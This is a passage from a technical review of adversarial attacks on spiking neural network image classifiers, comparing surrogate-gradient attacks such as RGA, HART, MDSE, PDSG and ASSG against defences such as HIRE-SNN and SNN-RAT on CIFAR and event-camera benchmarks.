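An attacker can also run the network for more steps than normal while computing the gradient, which gives a more accurate estimate of the rates. Bu calls this the time-extended attack. The finished image still has to fool the network when it runs for the normal number of steps.

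### Success rates and the leak

Bu's main tests used ε = 8/255. The success rates appear to cover only the images that each network had classified correctly, because they correspond to whole numbers of images on that basis (86.2777%, for instance, is 8,029 of the 9,306 images that one network got right). For three directly encoded VGG-11 networks with eight time steps, one-step FGSM succeeded at these rates:

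| Leak factor | Standard surrogate attack | RGA |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no leak) | 86.3% | 93.7% |
| 0.9 | 89.9% | 94.4% |
| 0.5 | 91.7% | 93.6% |

On the network without a leak, the better gradient lowered robust accuracy from 12.8% to 5.8%. Doubling the number of steps raised RGA's success rate slightly further, to 94.7%, but did not improve the standard surrogate attack. The gains were larger on ResNet-17, a residual network, where the one-step attack's success rate rose from 84.2% to 92.9% in the white-box test and from 67.1% to 80.1% in the black-box test.

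The standard surrogate attack succeeds more often as the leak gets stronger. The Purdue group found the reverse in 2020, using adversarial examples transferred from a conventional network. With RGA, the success rate is almost the same at all three leak factors. The leak thus affected how well the standard gradient worked much more than how often a one-step attack could succeed.

Bu also compared six spiking networks, with leak factors from 0.5 to 1.0, to a conventional network with quantised activations, which can take only a few values. A firing rate over eight steps can take only nine values, so without quantisation, coarse signals alone could have given the spiking networks an advantage. The standard surrogate attack succeeded about as often on the spiking networks as FGSM did on the conventional one, sometimes a little more and sometimes a little less. RGA succeeded more often on all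 six. Bu concluded that spiking networks of leaky neurons are no more robust than conventional networks.

That is good evidence against a large protective effect, but all the attacks in the comparison took one step. Their success depends on how reliable the gradient is at the original image, as well as on how many adversarial examples exist. Taking more steps at the same ε would not have settled the ranking, because the networks would have had almost no accuracy left to compare. When Bu ran five-step PGD on the VGG-11 without a leak, it succeeded on 99.5% of images with the standard gradient and 99.8% with RGA, and the other directly encoded CIFAR networks did no better. A fairer test needs a smaller perturbation. The same laboratory tested the leak this way with its next attack, but did not include a conventional network for comparison.

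### Putting some of the timing back

RGA assigns the same slope to any two neurons with the same average current. Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*, showed with a small example why this loses something. An integrate-and-fire neuron with a threshold of 1 receives a current of 1.5 at three of six steps and −0.5 at the other three, so the average is always 0.5. With a soft reset, the number of spikes depends on the order:

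| Order of the currents | Potential at each step, before any reset | Spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1.5, 0, 1.5, 0, 1.5, 0 | 3 |
| Positive first | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 1, −0.5, −1 | 4 |
| Negative first | −0.5, −1, −1.5, 0, 1.5, 2 | 2 |

Their attack, HART, keeps the averaging over time but takes the slope from the potentials that actually occurred. The forward pass again runs unchanged. In the backward pass, HART first cuts every link that would carry the gradient from one time step to an earlier one. At each step it then evaluates a triangular surrogate,

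(1/γ²) · max(0, γ − |U − θ|)

where γ is half the width of the triangle's base. It averages these values over all the steps and uses the average as the neuron's slope. The attacker can add up the surrogate values during the forward pass, so the backward pass costs no more than in a network without time.

RGA gives each of the three neurons above a slope of 0.5. HART with γ = 1 gives 0.25 to the first two and 0.08 to the third, whose potential was far from the threshold at most steps. With γ = 2 the slopes are 0.31, 0.23 and 0.17. A larger γ widens the triangle, which makes the slopes more similar for neurons with the same average current, as in a pure rate attack. A narrower triangle gives larger slopes to neurons that came close to firing or only just fired. Hao and colleagues chose γ by trying several values on each kind of network, and the best values were smaller for leaky neurons.

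They also worked out how strongly the order of the current should affect the rate. Under simplifying assumptions, including a soft reset and uniformly distributed potentials, the variation among neurons with equal average current is proportional to

((T − 1)(1 − β)² + 1) / T²

where T is the number of time steps. For eight steps, a leak factor of 0.5 gives 2.75 times the variation of a neuron without a leak. This seems to clash with the shuffle test, in which the network with the strongest leak lost the least accuracy among those with a hard reset. But the formula describes single neurons, and the next layer adds up the spikes of many. When the order is random, their deviations probably cancel to a large extent. An attacker chooses changes whose effects add up.

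With FGSM at ε = 8/255, HART succeeded on 96.2% of images for the VGG-11 without a leak and on 96.3% for the one with a leak factor of 0.5, two to three points above RGA. Harder tests with PGD separated the attacks more clearly. All these figures are success rates on correctly classified images:

| Target | Standard surrogate | RGA | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no leak, ε = 2/255 | 65.6% | 61.4% | 65.3% |
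| CIFAR-10, leak factor 0.5, ε = 2/255 | 66.3% | 62.1% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, ε = 8/255 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, leak factor 0.5 | 71.1% | 62.1% | 74.1% |

RGA comes last in every row. Its advantage over the standard surrogate attack is therefore mainly an advantage in one-step attacks, and anyone who had used it alone on the adversarially trained network would have reported a robust accuracy of 23.0%. HART left that network with 14.8%, and with 10.7% after Hao and colleagues restarted the ten-step attack five times from random points. The event-camera row is also hard to reconcile with a network that works by rates alone, since discarding time from the gradient cost RGA nine points there. (For this row Hao and colleagues tried both HART's own gradient and an equal mixture with the standard one, and reported whichever succeeded more often.)

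Some of HART's gain comes from tuning the surrogate. When Hao and colleagues also tuned the width in the standard attack on the network without a leak, one-step success rose from 86.3% to 90.4%, compared with 96.2% for HART. The rest of the gain comes from cutting the links through time and averaging. Hao and colleagues take the result as a sign that the networks retain both rate and timing information. It also suggests that in these image classifiers the gradient's path through time, which should have carried the timing, added more error than useful information. Consistent with this, HART gained ten points over the standard one-step attack on the network without a leak, but fewer than five with a leak factor of 0.5, where errors from distant time steps fade anyway. Wang and colleagues object that the derivation of HART holds for one particular neuron model and may not hold for others.

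The first two rows of the table provide the missing test of the leak at a small ε. Under the standard surrogate attack, the two networks look about equally robust, with 32.0% accuracy without a leak and 30.8% with one. Under the most effective of the three attacks on each network, accuracy stays at 32.0% without a leak but drops to 19.8% with one. The leaky network was therefore less robust, which the standard surrogate gradient had hidden. The comparison uses only one network per leak factor, and an even stronger attack might close the gap by further reducing the accuracy of the network without a leak. But these white-box results do not support the claim that a leak protects against attacks.

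### Networks that rely on timing

The evidence so far comes from image classifiers that have little need for spike timing. Spiking networks can learn to use timing when a task requires it, as Yu, Sun and Goodman (2025) showed in *Beyond Rate Coding* with a standard dataset of spoken digits encoded as spike trains. They trimmed the recordings so that each input neuron sent the same number of spikes in every recording, which left only timing to distinguish the 20 classes. A network that receives only spike counts can then do no better than chance, or 5%. A spiking network trained with surrogate gradients reached 23.3%, and one that also learned how long to delay its signals reached 47.9%. As they replaced more of the spikes with randomly timed ones, accuracy fell back to chance. The shuffle result therefore applies to the usual image benchmarks and the networks trained on them, not to every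 spiking network.

If a network relies on timing, an attacker can also change the timing of its input. *Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that only moves events in time. It can shift an event to an earlier or later time bin at the same pixel, but it cannot add or delete events or put two in the same bin at one pixel. Moving an event is a discrete choice without a gradient, so the attack applies the surrogate-gradient idea to the input. It keeps a probability for each possible shift, uses an actual permitted rearrangement in the forward pass, and differentiates through the probability-weighted average in the backward pass.

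They used ten time bins and attacked 100 CIFAR10-DVS recordings that each network had classified correctly. Some networks received binary inputs, which recorded only whether an event had occurred in a bin, and others received event counts. When the attack could move every event by at most one bin, it succeeded on all 100 recordings for each of three spiking architectures with binary inputs, and on 98% to 100% for networks with event counts. When it could move only 4,000 events, about 4% of the total, but over any distance, it still succeeded on 73% to 100% of recordings with binary inputs.

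The number of events at each pixel never changed, so a network that depended only on the average input at each pixel would have given the same answers. These networks evidently depend on when their input arrives. Shuffling the hidden spikes lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on the same benchmark, but the two experiments used different networks and disturbed different spikes, so their results don't contradict each other. Robustness to random shuffling doesn't make a network robust to chosen changes in timing, just as in 2018 random flips of input spikes had done far less harm than chosen ones.

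*Neuromorphic Computing Paradigms Enhance Robustness through Spiking Neural Networks* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) makes the most ambitious recent case for timing as a protection. Ding and Yu had worked on RGA with Bu, so they knew how the usual leaky networks fared, but their claim here is about a different design. The encoder sends the most task-relevant information in the first time steps, and the network can answer early, before later disturbances have built up. They also add training methods meant to capture dependencies over time, and combine several encodings to balance robustness against accuracy on unaltered images. They describe temporal processing as a key factor in robustness and report up to twice the robustness of conventional networks on CIFAR-10.

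RGA's results don't refute this claim, because none of the networks Bu attacked had such an encoder or could produce an output early. Bu called for research on other neuron types and codes. However, an older result is evidence against it, since the small network of Bagheri and colleagues was easier to fool when it used a timing code than when it used a rate code.

The strength of the new claim depends on the attacks used to test it. Ding and colleagues' summary on their laboratory's website gives the twofold figure without specifying an attack, a perturbation bound or the two accuracies, so the summary doesn't establish that the attacks were adaptive. An adaptive attack on this design would raise the loss at the step where the network gives its answer, and would concentrate on whatever the encoder sends first. The accuracies matter too, because a twofold advantage can be a small absolute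 difference, as in the 2020 result on VGG5 (3.8% against 1.8%).

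## HIRE-SNN and SNN-RAT: two defences retested with other surrogate gradients

HIRE-SNN and SNN-RAT are training methods meant to make spiking networks robust, and both adapt adversarial training to networks that run over time. Ordinary adversarial training takes a lot of computation in these networks, because each gradient must be backpropagated through all the time steps and a ten-step inner attack needs ten such gradients for each batch of images. Both methods reduce the computation needed for the inner attack. The HIRE-SNN and SNN-RAT papers tested their defences with the standard surrogate attack. According to Özdenizci and Legenstein, they also relied only on Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs to rule out gradient masking.

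### Noise that changes during the run

Kundu and colleagues' HIRE-SNN (2021) starts from a conventional network trained without adversarial examples, converts it, and fine-tunes the spiking network on images with added noise. Xu and colleagues describe the procedure. The trainer divides the run into equal periods, for instance eight time steps into two periods of four. At the end of each period, the trainer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to both the weights and the pixels. The weights, thresholds and leak factors move so as to lower the loss, while the noise κ moves so as to raise it:

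κ ← clip(κ + εₛ · sign(∇ₓL), −εₜ, εₜ)

Here εₛ is the size of one noise step and εₜ is the most noise any pixel may receive. In the next period, the network processes the same image with the updated noise, so one image supplies several adversarial variants. The noise adds no training time because training already requires the backward pass to update the weights.

The drawback of this saving is that the noise takes only a single step per period, so the network trains against an attack much weaker than the ones a careful tester would run. Özdenizci and Legenstein described the original benefits as marginal and noted that the networks were relatively small.

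### A limit on amplification

Some of the researchers behind SNN-RAT (Ding, Bu and colleagues, 2022) later developed the rate gradient attack. SNN-RAT combines single-step adversarial training with a limit on each layer's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the layer can amplify a change in its input. Amplification compounds with depth. If each of eleven layers can make the difference between two inputs 1.5 times larger, the network can make it up to 86 times larger. Keeping every layer's constant at or below 1 prevents the network from amplifying the difference at all.

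For conventional networks, one way to impose such a limit is to keep the weight matrices close to orthogonal, since a matrix with orthonormal rows cannot lengthen the difference between two inputs. SNN-RAT applies this idea to spiking networks. The limit can't remove the firing threshold, so a tiny change can still make a neuron just below it emit a full spike, but the weights can control how far that spike moves the potentials in the next layer.

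SNN-RAT scaled to deeper networks than earlier methods did and became the defence that later work tried to beat. Ding and colleagues trained it with perturbations of up to 2/255 and tested it at 8/255. Its accuracy under seven-step PGD was 21.16% on CIFAR-10 and 11.31% on CIFAR-100. Özdenizci and Legenstein downloaded the trained networks and got the same figures with the same attack.

### Why the attacker may use any surrogate

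A trained spiking network classifies an image using only its weights, thresholds, leak factors and number of time steps. The surrogate gradient affects only the backward pass, so changing it leaves the network's outputs the same. An adversarial example found with an unusual surrogate is therefore as valid as any other, because the network still has to misclassify it in an ordinary forward pass.

This also means that a defender can't restrict the attacker to the training surrogate or treat keeping it secret as protection. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that someone who obtains an inference-only network may have no way of knowing which surrogate its developers used. Such an attacker has to pick one. Even an attacker who knows the training surrogate has no particular reason to prefer it, since its developers chose it to find good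 weights, not harmful changes to an image.

### Eight ways to attack HIRE-SNN

Xu and colleagues trained HIRE-SNN networks themselves, following the original recipe with two periods. On unaltered images, a VGG-16 reached 89.0% on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-11 reached 66.1% on CIFAR-100. They then attacked 1,000 correctly classified images per network at ε = 0.031, with 40 attack steps and seven common surrogates. They added an eighth, the gradient rule that belongs to HIRE-SNN itself. These are the attack success rates:

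| Surrogate in the attack | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, APGD | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise exponential | 17.6% | 31.3% | 19.4% | 26.2% |
| Sigmoid | 45.3% | 65.8% | 30.4% | 37.9% |
| Rectangle | 35.6% | 69.1% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Triangle | 49.6% | 80.7% | 95.1% | 95.9% |
| Bell curve ("erfc") | 49.7% | 80.7% | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| Arctangent | 66.7% | 91.1% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
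| Fast sigmoid | 84.9% | 93.6% | 78.4% | 80.8% |
| HIRE-SNN's own rule | 96.4% | 98.5% | 69.1% | 68.0% |

A third attack, PGD with added momentum, showed the same spread, from 16.9% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.0% to 93.8% on CIFAR-100.

The APGD results for CIFAR-10, converted to robust accuracy, range from 61% with the least effective surrogate to 1.3% with the most effective, all on the same weights. A tester who had used only the piecewise exponential would have reported a remarkably strong defence.

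On CIFAR-10, the surrogate gradient used to train HIRE-SNN gave the strongest attack, so the standard attack, which uses that surrogate, would have exposed the weakness. On CIFAR-100, an attack with the same surrogate succeeded on only 68.0% of images, which would have suggested a robust accuracy of about 21%. A plain triangular surrogate reduced robust accuracy to 2.7%. A tester who runs only the standard attack therefore cannot tell whether the training surrogate is a strong choice or a poor one.

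HIRE-SNN gave hardly any protection once the attacker had a suitable surrogate gradient. Attacks using the best of the seven common surrogates fooled it on 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.0%, 94.1% and 94.6% for three undefended spiking networks. The architectures and numbers of time steps differed, so small gaps mean little, but there is no sign of a large benefit. On CIFAR-100, HIRE-SNN did slightly better than the undefended networks: it was fooled on 95.9% of images, and they were fooled on at least 99.0%.

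### Rankings that change with the network

Xu and colleagues ran the same tests on spiking networks trained with three other adversarial methods. TIC was designed for spiking networks and uses the loss to control how information is spread over the time steps. The other two methods came from work on conventional networks. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stops each inner attack soon after it succeeds. The method labelled DM adds many images made by a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and penalises the network when its output for an adversarial image differs from its output for the original.

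The robust accuracies below follow from the best APGD success rate and each network's accuracy on unaltered images:

| Method, dataset | Accuracy on unaltered images | APGD success, worst to best surrogate | Robust accuracy under the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIRE-SNN, CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 31.3% to 98.5% | 1.3% |
| TIC, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 99.7% to 100% | 0% |
| FAT, CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | 54.6% to 73.2% | 19.6% |
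| DM, CIFAR-10 | 66.8% | 34.1% to 56.0% | 29.4% |
| HIRE-SNN, CIFAR-100 | 66.1% | 26.2% to 95.9% | 2.7% |
| TIC, CIFAR-100 | 72.1% | 99.1% to 100% | 0% |
| FAT, CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 82.2% to 90.6% | 3.8% |
| DM, CIFAR-100 | 41.0% | 44.8% to 64.3% | 14.6% |

The methods borrowed from conventional networks were more robust than those designed for spiking networks, but their accuracy on unaltered images was much lower. The choice of surrogate gradient changes the defences' ranking as well as their scores. On CIFAR-10, HIRE-SNN looks more robust than DM when the attack uses the least effective surrogate, but with the most effective one, HIRE-SNN's accuracy drops to almost zero and DM's to 29.4%.

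No surrogate was best against every network. Of the seven common ones, the fast sigmoid was the strongest against HIRE-SNN on CIFAR-10 and the weakest against DM. The piecewise exponential failed badly on both HIRE-SNN networks but worked best against two undefended spiking networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. One plausible reason is again that the distance between the neurons' potentials and their thresholds differs from network to network. At a distance of 1, the fast sigmoid used in these tests is still at 40% of its peak, while the arctangent has dropped to 9%.

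### Switching surrogates in mid-attack

If the best surrogate depends on the network, it may also depend on the image and on how far the attack has progressed. Xu and colleagues therefore built Mixed Dynamic Spiking Estimation (MDSE), which makes a new choice at every step. Starting from the current image xₖ, it computes a gradient with each surrogate u in a set U. It takes a trial step with each of them, measures the loss of the real network on the resulting images, and continues with the surrogate that raised the loss most:

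uₖ = the u in U for which L(xₖ + stepᵤ) is largest

The attack uses a forward pass to compare the surrogates by the actual loss, so it chooses one with a small, accurate gradient over one with a large, misleading gradient. This requires one gradient computation per surrogate at every step. The choice is also greedy, so the surrogate that gains most at one step may leave the attack worse off later.

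The "mixed" part of the attack deals with several networks at once. Because adversarial examples often fail to transfer between different kinds of network, someone could defend a system by combining two. MDSE adds up the gradients gₘ of all the targets, each with its own weights aₘ:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(Σ aₘ · gₘ))

The attack uses a separate weight for every network and every pixel. After each step, it adjusts the weights to shrink the margin by which the correct class leads the next best one. This requires differentiating through the sign function, which is a step function like the spike. The attack replaces the missing derivative with a smooth bump, so it contains its own surrogate gradient.

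The tests used pairs of networks, and an attack only counted as successful if both members misclassified the image. For the adversarially trained spiking networks on CIFAR-10, the success rates were:

| Pair | Best attack on a single member | Mixed attack, one surrogate | Mixed attack, several surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIC and HIRE-SNN | 57.8% | 66.4% | 68.5% |
| FAT and HIRE-SNN | 11.6% | 22.6% | 47.1% |
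| DM and HIRE-SNN | 8.5% | 21.4% | 38.5% |
| DM and FAT | 22.2% | 23.2% | 29.7% |
| FAT and TIC | 10.3% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| DM and TIC | 8.6% | 22.2% | 25.4% |

MDSE can use a different surrogate for each member of a pair. Mixing the gradients accounts for part of the gain, and switching surrogates accounts for the rest. Switching helped most when HIRE-SNN was paired with FAT or DM. The choice of surrogate had also made the most difference for HIRE-SNN in the single-network tests on CIFAR-10.

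The rates look low beside those for single networks because an image has to fool both members. DM alone withstood APGD on 44% of images, and fooling the pair can't be easier than fooling DM alone. Xu and colleagues also tried several combinations of surrogates for each attack and reported the best, so the figures assume an attacker who can do the same. They did not report how MDSE compares with the best fixed surrogate on a single network, which would have isolated the value of switching surrogates.

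### SNN-RAT and the ensemble test

Özdenizci and Legenstein use the simpler approach mentioned earlier. They run the whole attack separately with each surrogate and count an image as successfully attacked if any run succeeds. This ensemble never does worse than its best single run, whereas an attack that switches between surrogates could in principle do worse than one that uses only the best surrogate.

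Their ensemble has nineteen members. Sixteen are familiar surrogates: triangles of five widths, rectangles of five widths, and six exponentials that differ in height and steepness. One takes its derivative from the neurons' average firing rates, and another replaces the spiking neurons with ReLUs in the backward pass. The last, straight-through estimation, treats the derivative of every spike as 1. Against SNN-RAT, FGSM attacks using straight-through estimation left accuracy within one point of the accuracy on unaltered images.

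The effect of the triangle's width shows why one member isn't enough. The table gives the accuracy left on CIFAR-10 after FGSM at ε = 8/255, for SNN-RAT and for a spiking network converted from an adversarially trained conventional one:

| Triangle's reach on either side of the threshold | SNN-RAT | Converted network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90.2% | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 82.2% | 39.3% |
| 1 (used in training) | 45.0% | 53.6% |
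| 2 | 39.3% | 74.4% |
| 3 | 43.2% | 83.6% |

The training surrogate was a mediocre choice for attacking both networks. A wider triangle worked better against one and a narrower triangle against the other. Even the best single surrogate failed on some images where others succeeded. Against SNN-RAT, the best was an exponential, which left accuracy at 36.9%, while all nineteen members together reduced it to 32.8%. The best surrogate therefore varies between images even within one network, as Xu and colleagues assumed when they designed MDSE.

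With iterative attacks the published robustness of SNN-RAT shrank further:

| Attack at ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74% | 69.32% |
| 7-step PGD, training surrogate | 21.16% | 11.31% |
| 7-step PGD, ensemble | 13.47% | 7.76% |
| 20-step PGD, ensemble | 10.06% | 6.04% |
| 40-step PGD, ensemble | 9.45% | 5.84% |
| APGD, ensemble | 9.07% | 5.22% |
| Targeted APGD, ensemble | 7.69% | 4.72% |

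The second and third rows differ only in the surrogates, and changing them cut the reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than a third. Most of the remaining drop came from using more steps and from the targeted attack, which pushes each image towards nine wrong classes in turn until one attempt works. Those two changes would also lower a conventional network's robust accuracy, so not all of the fall from 21.16% to 7.69% is evidence of a bad gradient.

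SNN-RAT held up better than HIRE-SNN. Under the 20-step ensemble attack, it kept 10.06% accuracy, while an undefended spiking network of the same design kept 0.00%. The defence works, but at this perturbation bound it gives roughly a third to a half of the protection that the original test indicated.

The ensemble was also stronger than Bu's rate gradient attack. With 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, the rate gradient left SNN-RAT with 17.98% accuracy. Özdenizci and Legenstein suggest adding the rate gradient to the ensemble.

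### Robustness carried over from a conventional network

Özdenizci and Legenstein suspect that direct adversarial training teaches a spiking network to withstand attacks that use the surrogate gradient it was trained with, but leaves it vulnerable to attacks that use other surrogates. Their own defence does most of the adversarial training on a conventional network, whose exact gradients make a ten-step inner attack computationally feasible and reliable. They then convert the network to a spiking one and fine-tune it for 60 to 80 epochs.

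The fine-tuning minimises a sum of two terms:

L(x) + β · D(x′, x)

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. D measures how much the network's class probabilities change between the image x and an adversarial version x′, and β sets how much this change counts. Training creates x′ by adding a little random noise to x and then taking one gradient step. Fine-tuning adjusts the firing thresholds as well as the weights. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under the ensemble attack was 13.2% with adjustable thresholds and 11.5% with fixed ones.

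These converted networks were more robust than SNN-RAT. On CIFAR-10, a converted VGG11 kept 16.1% accuracy under the targeted attack when its source network was trained with the best of three kinds of adversarial training, twice as much as SNN-RAT. The lead on CIFAR-100 was smaller (6.4% against 4.7%).

Each spiking network has a conventional source with the same layout, so the two types can also be compared unusually directly. The spiking-network columns and the source column all show results under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training that also penalise changes in the network's output.

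| Dataset, training of the source | Source network | Spiking, training surrogate | Spiking, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 21.15% | 37.42% | 13.18% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 32.94% | 62.03% | 19.65% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 27.54% | 49.90% | 17.79% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 9.46% | 12.56% | 7.64% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 10.74% | 12.97% | 7.79% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 14.72% | 14.27% | 8.90% |

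Under the ensemble, every spiking network is less robust than its source network. With the training surrogate, the spiking networks appear almost twice as robust as their sources on CIFAR-10, which would have supported the claim that spikes protect a network. One of Athalye and colleagues' checks would also have exposed this false advantage, because examples transferred from the source network lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack with the training surrogate did.

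The ensemble column isn't a fully fair comparison either. An attacker with nineteen attempts per image will catch some images by luck that a single attempt would miss, and the source networks faced only one run of PGD. Özdenizci and Legenstein acknowledge that the attacks are not equivalent. They also tested the sources with AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks for conventional networks. After standard adversarial training, the sources kept 16.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 7.05% on CIFAR-100, against 13.18% and 7.64% for the spiking networks under the ensemble version of PGD. The spiking network is slightly ahead on CIFAR-100 in that comparison, but the targeted attack lowers the spiking figures to 9.19% and 5.41%. When each network is judged by the strongest attack reported against it, the source leads in all six comparisons.

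It is harder to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from spikes, because fine-tuning changes the weights. Some fine-tuning is unavoidable, since straight after conversion the networks do no better than chance at eight time steps, partly because their normalisation layers need new statistics. After one round of fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training kept 11.4% under attack, and 60 rounds raised this only to 13.2%. When the fine-tuning used no adversarial examples, the network still kept 10.0%. So most of the robustness came from the source network, and the later training added a few points.

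The fine-tuning may also have destroyed some of the source network's robustness. Its inner attack took one step within 2/255, and larger perturbations made the process unstable. A source that Özdenizci and Legenstein had trained at the full 8/255 kept 53.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while the best spiking network they obtained from it kept 26.9%. That loss could be due to the spikes, weaker fine-tuning, or both. In this experiment, none of the spiking networks showed a white-box advantage over its source once the attacker tried more than one surrogate. Özdenizci and Legenstein acknowledge this, but they did find an advantage in black-box tests.

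Two of the same researchers extended the method in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues, 2025). They first prune the adversarially trained source network, using learned scores for how much each connection contributes to accuracy under attack rather than simply deleting the smallest weights. They then convert the pruned network and keep the deleted connections at zero during fine-tuning. Compared with spiking networks that keep all their connections, the resulting networks store up to 100 times fewer weights, and Schmolli and colleagues estimate that they are up to 8.6 times more energy-efficient.

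They adopted the ensemble as their standard test and warned that attacking with only the training surrogate can give a false sense of security. On TinyImageNet they added the rate gradient attack as a separate test. This work applies the ensemble test to a new defence from the start, but it comes from the same laboratory in Graz, so it is not an independent endorsement of ensemble testing.

### Fitting the surrogate to the network

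*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* proposes calculating the surrogate gradient's width from the network under attack, instead of trying many widths as an ensemble does. Its method, potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG), measures the spread of the membrane potentials while the network runs and uses that spread as the width. The attacker needs the network's weights but does not need to know which surrogate was used in training.

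The derivation begins with a way of estimating slopes without derivatives. Take a neuron with potential U, shift the potential up and down by the same random amount zδ, and see whether the output changes:

slope ≈ z · (S(U + zδ) − S(U − zδ)) / 2δ

S is the spike function, z a random number and δ a constant that sets the scale. If both shifted potentials lie on the same side of the threshold θ, the difference is zero. If the shift is large enough for them to straddle it, the estimate is |z|/2δ. Averaging over all values of z then gives a smooth function of the distance to the threshold. With a normal distribution for z and δ equal to σ, the standard deviation of the potentials, the average is a bell curve:

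∂S/∂U ≈ 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(U − θ)² / 2σ²)

The neuron from the first section has a potential of 0.6 and a threshold of 1. If the potentials in its network have a standard deviation of 0.5, the surrogate equals 0.58 and the neuron contributes to the attacker's gradient. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the surrogate is about 0.001 and the neuron contributes almost nothing. This is sensible because potentials in such a network seldom move by the 0.4 that the neuron needs to reach its threshold.

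Neurons fire much less than half the time, so most potentials lie below the threshold, and a curve centred on the threshold gives most of its weight to neurons that are not firing. An attack guided by this curve would mainly create new spikes rather than suppress existing ones. PDSG therefore moves the centre of the curve up by half a standard deviation.

The derivation assumes that the potentials follow a normal distribution and that the attack doesn't change that distribution. Using a standard normal z is also accurate only for potentials near the average, while the neurons that matter most to an attacker have potentials near the threshold. The paper acknowledges this last problem and offers the shift as a correction. The formula is best treated as a reasonable rule for choosing a width, and it still needs to be tested.

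Apart from the shift, this surrogate is the same bell curve as the "erfc" surrogate in Xu and colleagues' experiments, but its width adapts to the network. With a fixed width, erfc was at most four percentage points behind the best surrogate on their undefended CIFAR networks at ε = 0.031, but 18 points behind on HIRE-SNN. An adaptive width should help most in cases like HIRE-SNN.

The paper reports that PDSG outperformed earlier attacks on spiking networks, including RGA and HART, across various networks and datasets. Its most prominent result is a 100% success rate on ImageNet without knowledge of the training surrogate. ImageNet is not the hardest test of a new surrogate, because undefended networks are easy to fool there. Xu and colleagues had already reached 100% on two such networks at ε = 0.031 with the fixed piecewise exponential, the surrogate that did worst against HIRE-SNN.

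## Adaptive surrogate gradients and the parallel spiking neuron

An ensemble attack tries many fixed surrogates on each image, and PDSG fits a surrogate width to the potentials of a whole batch of images. Wang and colleagues (CVPR, June 2026) introduced the adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG), which varies the surrogate between neurons, time steps and images and updates it at every step of the attack. Combined with a new optimiser, ASSG reduced the robust accuracy of a spiking network with plain adversarial training to about 12% on CIFAR-10, half its accuracy under the standard surrogate attack. The biggest drop was in a network of parallel spiking neurons, an unusual neuron type.

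### Sharp and flat surrogates

A sharp surrogate (tall and narrow) is more accurate than a flat one (low and wide) because its integral is almost the abrupt step of a real spike. But it also makes more of the gradient vanish, as the narrow rectangle did in the first section. A flat surrogate lets more of the gradient through but can steer the attack in the wrong direction.

Wang and colleagues put a number on the vanishing. They require a surrogate g to be symmetrical about the threshold, never to rise with distance from it, and to enclose an area of 1. If u is the potential minus the threshold, the vanishing degree is

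G(u) = ∫ g(t) dt, taken from −|u| to |u|

The vanishing degree, G, is the share of the area under the surrogate that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron's potential does. It is 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 far away. For the true derivative of the spike, all the area is at the threshold, so G is 1 everywhere else. The neuron from the first section has a potential of 0.6 and a threshold of 1. Its vanishing degree is 0.64 with the triangular surrogate that reaches 1 on either side of the threshold, and 1 with the rectangular surrogate that reaches only 0.25.

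Let α be the sharpness, so that doubling α makes the surrogate twice as tall and half as wide. The attacker wants α as large as possible without losing too much of the gradient. Since g never rises with distance, G climbs steeply at first and then levels off. For a curve of this shape, the average of G over many distances can't exceed G at the average distance (Jensen's inequality). To keep the average vanishing degree at or below a chosen limit A, it is therefore enough that

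α ≤ G₁⁻¹(A) / E|u|

Here G₁ is the vanishing degree of the same surrogate at sharpness 1, G₁⁻¹(A) is the distance at which G₁ reaches A, and E|u| is the neuron's average distance from the threshold. ASSG uses the largest α that this bound allows.

The default surrogate is the arctangent one, for which both functions have simple formulas:

g(u) = α / (2 · (1 + (παu/2)²))

G(u) = (2/π) · arctan(πα|u|/2)

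Setting G equal to A at the average distance gives

α = (2/π) · tan(πA/2) / E|u|

With A = 0.87, the sharpness is about 3.07/E|u|. A neuron that is on average 0.1 from its threshold gets a sharpness of 31, and one at an average distance of 1 gets 3.1. Their slopes at those distances are 0.63 and 0.063, a ratio of ten to one. If both neurons had a sharpness of 31, the ratio would be 96 to one and the farther neuron would have almost no influence on the attack. If both had a sharpness of 3.1, the ratio would be 20 to one.

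The bound limits how much of the gradient vanishes on average, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest points in the right direction. The theory also doesn't determine which A is best. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0.82 to 0.90 and reported the most successful one for each network, though they found the choice made little difference.

### Measuring the distance during the attack

The average distance depends on the image and changes as the attack alters it. ASSG therefore keeps a running average M of |u| for every neuron at every time step, and a second running average D of how far |u| strays from M:

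M ← 0.9 · M + 0.1 · |u|

D ← 0.9 · D + 0.1 · | |u| − M |

α = 3.07 / (M + 1.5 · D)

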